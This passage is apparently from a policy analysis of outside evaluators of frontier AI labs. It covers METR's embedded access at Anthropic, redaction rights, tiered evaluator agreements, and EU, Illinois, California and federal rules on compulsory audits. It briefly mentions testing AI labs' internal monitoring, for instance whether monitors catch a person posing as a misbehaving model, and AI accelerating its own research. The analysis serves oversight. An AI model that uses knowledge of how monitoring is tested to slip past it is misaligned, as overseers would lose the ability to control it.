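Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This should work better than a questionnaire, because an evaluator with access to internal systems can find documents nobody thought to mention.

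If these six people can use what Anthropic's risk assessors use, they can presumably also test models without the block on AI research, which probably settles the question that started the July argument for them. But they are there to assess risk, and the agreement doesn't give METR's other researchers, or any of the groups on Nardo's list, a better model for their own work.

Evaluators don't get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Withholding the first two is reasonable, and an evaluator could do most of its work without them. But METR relied on information about architecture in the spring to find that the labs' best models had to write out long reasoning. Without it, evaluators would have a harder time finding out if a new design removed that limit.

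Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR therefore has to persuade Anthropic that a detail matters before seeing it, and Anthropic can refuse.

METR also accepted restrictions on its own staff. The six work under binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing. These restrictions are better than banning METR from working with other labs, which would have made it hard to repeat anything like the Frontier Risk Report. But METR colleagues who might catch a mistake can't check the evidence.

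Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR told reporters that its report would also describe the scope of the work, its access and other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

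The right to dispute a redaction is valuable because it lets evaluators show readers that a cut is contested, even though readers still won't know what was removed or which side is right. A journalist or a legislator can then ask Anthropic to explain, and Anthropic has to consider this before it makes a cut. Labs didn't have to consider it when they removed supporting details from the Frontier Risk Report.

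### The three tiers

METR's terms are the best of three levels that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | More information | Roughly an employee's |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's approval | No approval needed | Similar to the second tier |
| Redactions | Anthropic can withhold approval | Evaluator can dispute them publicly | Evaluator can dispute them publicly |

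SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. After that review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

Anthropic wants to see whether a new evaluator can keep secrets and has the skills and resources for the job, which is reasonable for a subject where a careless paragraph could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic will also decide whether SecureBio moves up to the second tier, which gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle in its review of the company. If Anthropic blocks a harsh review, the public may not find out, because evaluators have the right to object publicly only from the second tier.

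METR's history suggests that an evaluator can criticize Anthropic and still be promoted. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and still reached the top tier. SecureBio is less well known, though, and can't count on the same treatment. Anthropic could reassure it by publishing the criteria for promotion and limiting them to competence and security. Anthropic could also let a first-tier evaluator announce that Anthropic had refused to approve a report, since the announcement wouldn't disclose anything dangerous.

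The tiers also show that "embedded evaluator" can mean less than it did in September, when Anthropic described people with access comparable to an employee's and presented Accenture as the first. By October, METR was the only evaluator with that level of access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic also expects evaluators not to depend on it financially, as Clubic points out, which is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture directly.

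### What METR published in November

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but neither really tests the October agreement. The work began in August, and Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that it was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, doesn't attribute any report to the embedded team. But the reports do show how much a lab can remove even without a veto.

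The terms of this work allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

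Readers still got a good deal. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR could publish the benchmark analysis behind its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, including how far the figure moved under other ways of doing the analysis (from 1.1 to 2.9 times). METR could even discuss recent unreleased models under codenames, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

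Outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust. METR wrote that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. That may be the most worrying sentence in the report, because it implies that the acceleration could continue, and as thezvi points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The safety reason is serious because, if METR is right that AI is accelerating AI research, publishing those details could make the acceleration worse. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

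Whether the narrower October terms would have preserved the evidence depends on the categories. If one of them covers details of training and computing power, which Anthropic gives as examples of commercially sensitive information, a report on AI research could lose much the same material. A report on a security incident would probably lose less, because what went wrong is easier to separate from how the model works. The right to dispute a redaction might matter most for reports on AI research, where METR would find it hardest to explain what was missing.

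The other November report is better evidence of METR's freedom. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the company's public claims with what METR knew. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

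Nobody could have made that comparison without inside access. METR published it a week after its period of access ended, in the month Anthropic planned to go public. It comes closer to an unwelcome finding about risk than METR's review in May did. But investors may like hearing that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before, so this case doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that could stop a launch.

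### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has described its principles more clearly than its contracts. It said on 9 October that it was finalising agreements with outside assessors. Later that month, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedding them, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Amodei's proposal in September.

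OpenAI still admitted evaluators for particular projects. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring, compared with the six days outsiders had for the Hugging Face investigation. METR published the test on 22 October. But when a project ends, OpenAI decides whether there will be another. METR would obviously like terms similar to those in its agreement with Anthropic, but that agreement doesn't bind OpenAI.

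An OpenAI contract consistent with the company's September principles would specify, before work begins, which records and models the assessor is entitled to. It would also need to cover redactions. OpenAI lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions, but that is less than a right to argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

### What Anthropic still decides

Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this was a concern at both companies. Clubic reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, don't consider METR truly independent of Anthropic, because METR came out of the AI safety movement and Anthropic has close ties to that movement. METR refuses money from the labs and can't accept donations from their employees, which partly answers the criticism. But whichever group Anthropic picked, someone could say it had picked a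 friend. A fund or a public body might well choose METR too, but its choice wouldn't raise that suspicion.

The public descriptions of the agreement give less detail about how it could end. A contract could require a lab to give months of notice, or to explain itself publicly, before ending the arrangement, but neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions such a term. Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, so it can presumably decline to renew it. Ending it early would be embarrassing because so many people know that METR is there, and this public knowledge gives METR protection that a secret arrangement could not.

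METR is also the only party outside Anthropic that can enforce the terms. If Anthropic withheld a document it had promised, METR could complain, publicise the refusal or, in theory, sue. Customers and governments that rely on METR's reports aren't parties to the contract, so they would have no claim of their own if METR decided that a refusal wasn't worth contesting.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, so Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervision weakens its case. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss things in the areas they don't reach. By Nardo's estimate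 of about 5,000 staff, Anthropic has more than 800 employees for each METR evaluator.

Bot Mutiny reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews, or about 28 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. In that time, six full-time evaluators could put in 72 person-weeks, enough for roughly two or three studies of that depth on each new model. They could cover, say, AI research, misbehaviour by agents and perhaps one recent incident, but they couldn't also verify the security of the weights, the biology safeguards and every claim in a system card.

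Krell's conclusion is therefore right if "audit" means checking everything, but METR doesn't have to check everything to be useful. If Anthropic can't predict which documents the six will open, it has a reason to write all of them honestly. This works only while METR chooses its own questions, and a team that spends its time on reports Anthropic has asked it to review will lose some of that advantage. METR could show how it divides its time by publishing a list of what it examined and what it didn't get to.

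### Whether publicity brought more requests

The October announcement was a natural test of the worry that publicizing special access would lead other evaluators to badger labs for it. Anthropic disclosed that METR had a desk, a company laptop and no veto over its work, and that SecureBio had much less. Any evaluator with a grievance could now cite METR's terms as a precedent.

We can't tell from the announcement whether others then asked for the same. Anthropic was already in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face, when it published the tiers, so those talks can't have been a response. Measuring the effect would require a count of requests from before and after 15 October.

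Anthropic's decision to publish still suggests that it doesn't find requests for better access very burdensome. It could have given METR access without announcing it, as labs did with evaluators in 2023. Instead it published the terms and named an evaluator with worse ones, which invites SecureBio and everyone else to ask for better terms. It may have wanted credit for openness more than it minded the requests, and the tiers also let it refuse politely by telling an applicant who wants what METR has to start in the first tier.

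Evaluators who start in the first tier will still need Anthropic's approval to publish, so the tiers do more to reduce the lab's work in handling requests than to make new evaluators less dependent on it. A yearly count of how many groups applied for each tier, how many got in and how many moved up would show whether the first tier is a probation period or where Anthropic keeps most evaluators.

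## What the law requires labs to open to evaluators

Under its October tiers, Anthropic still decides which evaluators to admit and how much each one sees. A law could take that decision from the labs. The European Union and several American states have adopted rules on outside evaluation since 2025, and a bill is before Congress. But most of these rules let the lab choose its evaluator, and the most precise one is voluntary.

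### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models but leaves the method largely open. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

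Signatories to the Code must give a model's evaluators adequate access to it. Where appropriate, that includes activations, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training and earlier tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

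METR had half of the Code's 20 days for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example and Anthropic may not have relied on METR to comply. A lab could also use the words "as appropriate" to argue that an evaluator can manage without access to activations.

The drafters considered dropping outside evaluation, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final version makes it mandatory in most cases. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises the two exceptions. A lab can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

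The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, but the lab itself judges how similar the models are, partly from benchmark scores. If the new model has an ability that those benchmarks don't measure, no outsider will test for it. The exception for labs that can't find an evaluator is harder to abuse, since the lab has to start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The lab must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

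The Code's post-release rules bear most directly on the July dispute. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish criteria for judging applications. This is close to the formal application process that evaluators of AI research ability currently lack, which leaves them asking labs for access as a favour. However, a lab can set stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards, so very few evaluators may get it.

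The Code also bars labs from suing these evaluators, closing their accounts or otherwise retaliating against them for testing a model or publishing what they found. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They also have to follow the lab's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

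That is better than the approval right OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the limit on delay applies to test findings, and it probably wouldn't cover confidential documents a lab shares under a separate agreement. It's also unclear whether someone who tests a model through an ordinary account, without having applied, could claim the protection. An evaluator who suffers retaliation can complain to the Commission, but has no contract to enforce.

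### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act separately lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't settle whether the company complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. This power became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

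This power applies whether or not a company signed the Code, and the company doesn't choose the experts. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

The power is meant for particular investigations, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the lab tests each new model before launch. The experts also work for the Commission under confidentiality rules, so METR couldn't use the power to get access to a model for its own research.

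### The state laws

Illinois is the only American state to require outside audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls.

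*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the law's detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening conflicts of interest. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, but the company still hires the auditor. The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law expressly rules out private lawsuits, so an auditor who can't get a document has to persuade the attorney general to take up the problem.

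Law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. Crowell & Moring refers to an examination of model risks and mitigations, while Skadden and Wilson Sonsini describe a check on compliance. The difference matters because a lab writes its own safety framework. If the framework promises that outsiders will test the public version of each model for four days, and the lab keeps that promise, a compliance auditor should pass the lab even if the test could reveal little.

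When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that covers how far third-party evaluators took part in its assessment of catastrophic risk. A lab therefore can't keep outside evaluation entirely secret. But it may still be able to leave out whether the evaluator had the model without a particular safeguard, which was the detail at issue in July.

Illinois also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and update the employee every month, and covered employees can use a hotline at the attorney general's office. After the dismissals at OpenAI, it is valuable for staff who think their company is misleading an evaluator to have a safe place to complain. These protections don't give them permission to discuss the matter with METR.

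California took a softer approach in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay its verifier market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

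SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, and the office of its sponsor, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A lab might want an audit anyway, because a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though it wouldn't settle the case. The main benefit for now is a public list of qualified evaluators, which will make it harder for a lab on good terms with just one of them to argue that nobody else could do the work.

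New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require independent audits either. Like the Illinois law, it bars private lawsuits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would set duties that vary with a company's size.

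A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough. The verifier would also cover models the company uses only internally, for which voluntary evaluators depend most on the company's invitation.

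On request, the company would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. A verifier could argue that this includes a safeguard-minimised model. The EU Code is clearer because it names that version and gives an example of how long a test should take. The bill requires the verifier's report to describe any material limit on its access, so readers would at least know that access was incomplete.

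The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. So a company couldn't read a bad report first and then quietly leave, as the labs could for part of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

The company would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought too broad. The department could read the full text before ruling. By contrast, METR can only complain in public when it disagrees with Anthropic about a redaction.

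A company that withheld access could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as another violation. That is small for a company with $50 billion in turnover, which the Commission could fine $1.5 billion. A single refusal would have to last 1,500 days, more than four years, for the penalties to reach that amount. But the attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, and an order to hand over a model would help an evaluator more than a fine would.

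The company would still choose and pay its verifier, the arrangement that produced lenient reports in Gujarat. The bill partly addresses this by licensing verifiers. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence from the industry or failed to identify inadequate protection in models it had approved. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. Randomly assigning verifiers to companies would remove more of the pressure to be lenient, and the bill could include this with few other changes.

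None of this is law. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that after Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might proceed without Obernolte. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

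The July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on third-party auditing, which would probably prevent Illinois from enforcing its audits. Trahan's version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Evaluators have the least secure access to models for that kind of work.

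| Rule | Who must open up | To what | Who picks the evaluator | What comes out | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Companies that signed | The model, including the version with the fewest safeguards | The company | Findings on released models, usually within 30 business days | No set fine, but the company may have to prove compliance another way |
| EU AI Act, Commission's power | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The model, including source code | The Commission | What confidentiality rules allow | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
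| Illinois, from 2028 | Large developers | Evidence of compliance and internal controls | The company | The company's summary | Action by the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Whatever the parties agree | The company | Verifiers' annual reports on their methods | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), top level | Very large developers | Records, staff and systems | The company, from licensed verifiers | A redacted report | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |

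### Government testing by agreement

Like other evaluators, governments have mostly tested models with the labs' permission. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Without a law requiring access, the government's backing evidently did little to help the institute get it.

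Access improved soon afterwards. The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give its American counterpart access to major models before and after release. These agreements have lasted, and both institutes have since helped Anthropic test its classifiers. But the UK institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model. This is partly why it could do little in 2026 when it couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

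The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute gets. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A lab that gives the centre a model therefore can't currently promise the public a report. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though others think closer ties could bring the centre more money.

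The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little to what the law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could hire a friendly auditor, give it very little access and still claim to have complied.

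A 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would instead make government testing compulsory. The largest developers would have to submit models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A lab would then have no say over who tested its model. The public would depend on the department's competence and willingness to publish, and the centre's recent history is a reason to want private evaluators as well.

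### When a lab's consent isn't enough

A willing lab may also be unable to give an evaluator a model. A US export control directive in June 2026 preceded Fable 5's temporary withdrawal from the market. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the directive showed that the US government could interfere with access to a Mythos-class model.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued the same month, created a more lasting system. National security officials use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Participation is voluntary. The order gives no public criteria for trusted partners, so an evaluator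 can't tell whether it could become one.

The administration finished the testing framework in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner still described it as unpublished in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He calls the arrangement de facto licensing and asks whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to an American model even if the lab wanted to share it.

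So the government has restricted access at least once, but it isn't publicly known whether a lab needs official approval each time it gives a private evaluator a Mythos-class model. The commenter who worried in July that approval might be necessary was being reasonable, and the worry can't be dismissed because the framework is secret.

The order could cause problems even without a formal ban, because a lab in a hurry would be tempted to shorten the outside test. If the government takes 30 days and outside evaluators then take 20 business days, testing lasts about 58 days, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days. The government and private evaluators should therefore work at the same time where security allows.

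The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE's, which have secure facilities and don't rely on AI companies for money. They could be useful evaluators for classified cyber work but couldn't tell the public much about it.

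### Objections to compulsory access

Labs have a fair security argument against being forced to admit outsiders, because each additional person with access to a helpful-only model is another target for thieves. However, none of the audit rules in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act would force a lab to admit a particular group, since the lab chooses whom to hire. The bill would also let the lab insist on review at its own offices and restrict copying or note-taking by compliance auditors. For licensed verifiers, the lab could impose only reasonable restrictions narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets. That seems about right, because a verifier who can't take notes will struggle to write a detailed report.

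The security argument is stronger against the Commission, which can pick experts the lab has never worked with. But the Commission can also use secure facilities, and letting the company veto investigators would undermine their independence.

A shortage of evaluators is a more practical problem. The EU Code excuses labs that can't find a qualified evaluator, and under the FRONTIER Act the time limit for top-level assessments would begin only after the government had licensed a verifier able to take on a client. Both provisions are sensible, but they could exempt labs from the duty in practice for years if the standard for qualification were too high.

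Judging by a rough estimate, the shortage needn't last. METR's November study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If five very large developers each needed two reports a year, and each report examined five equally hard questions, the work would take 1,400 person-weeks, or about 30 full-time people working 46 weeks a year. The estimate leaves out management, security and failed tests, so the true figure might be two or three times as high. But 100 people isn't many for an industry this rich. It would be harder to find 100 who understand the models, can keep secrets and don't hope to work for a lab, but a guaranteed market for their services would help.

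The worry about box-ticking seems the most serious of the three. A lab audited each year against a framework it wrote itself has a reason to promise little, because it would be more likely to fail if it promised thorough outside testing than if it promised almost nothing. Regulators can weaken this incentive by setting minimum standards for the frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department do.

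Verifiers would also struggle to judge whether precautions are adequate. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a lab expects $50 billion in benefits from a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster, the model passes as long as the chance of disaster is below 5%. A verifier can't measure that chance to within a few percentage points. The verifier would also have to take the estimate of benefits largely from the lab, so a lab could use an optimistic sales forecast to justify an alarming level of risk.

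Verifiers can much more reliably answer narrower questions, such as whether a model without safeguards will help with an attack, whether monitoring catches an employee posing as a misbehaving model, and whether the lab's public report matches its internal one. A law that guaranteed access for those tests, with a minimum time and a right to publish the results, would help evaluators more than a duty to certify that a model is acceptable. The EU Code already contains much of the wording for such a law.
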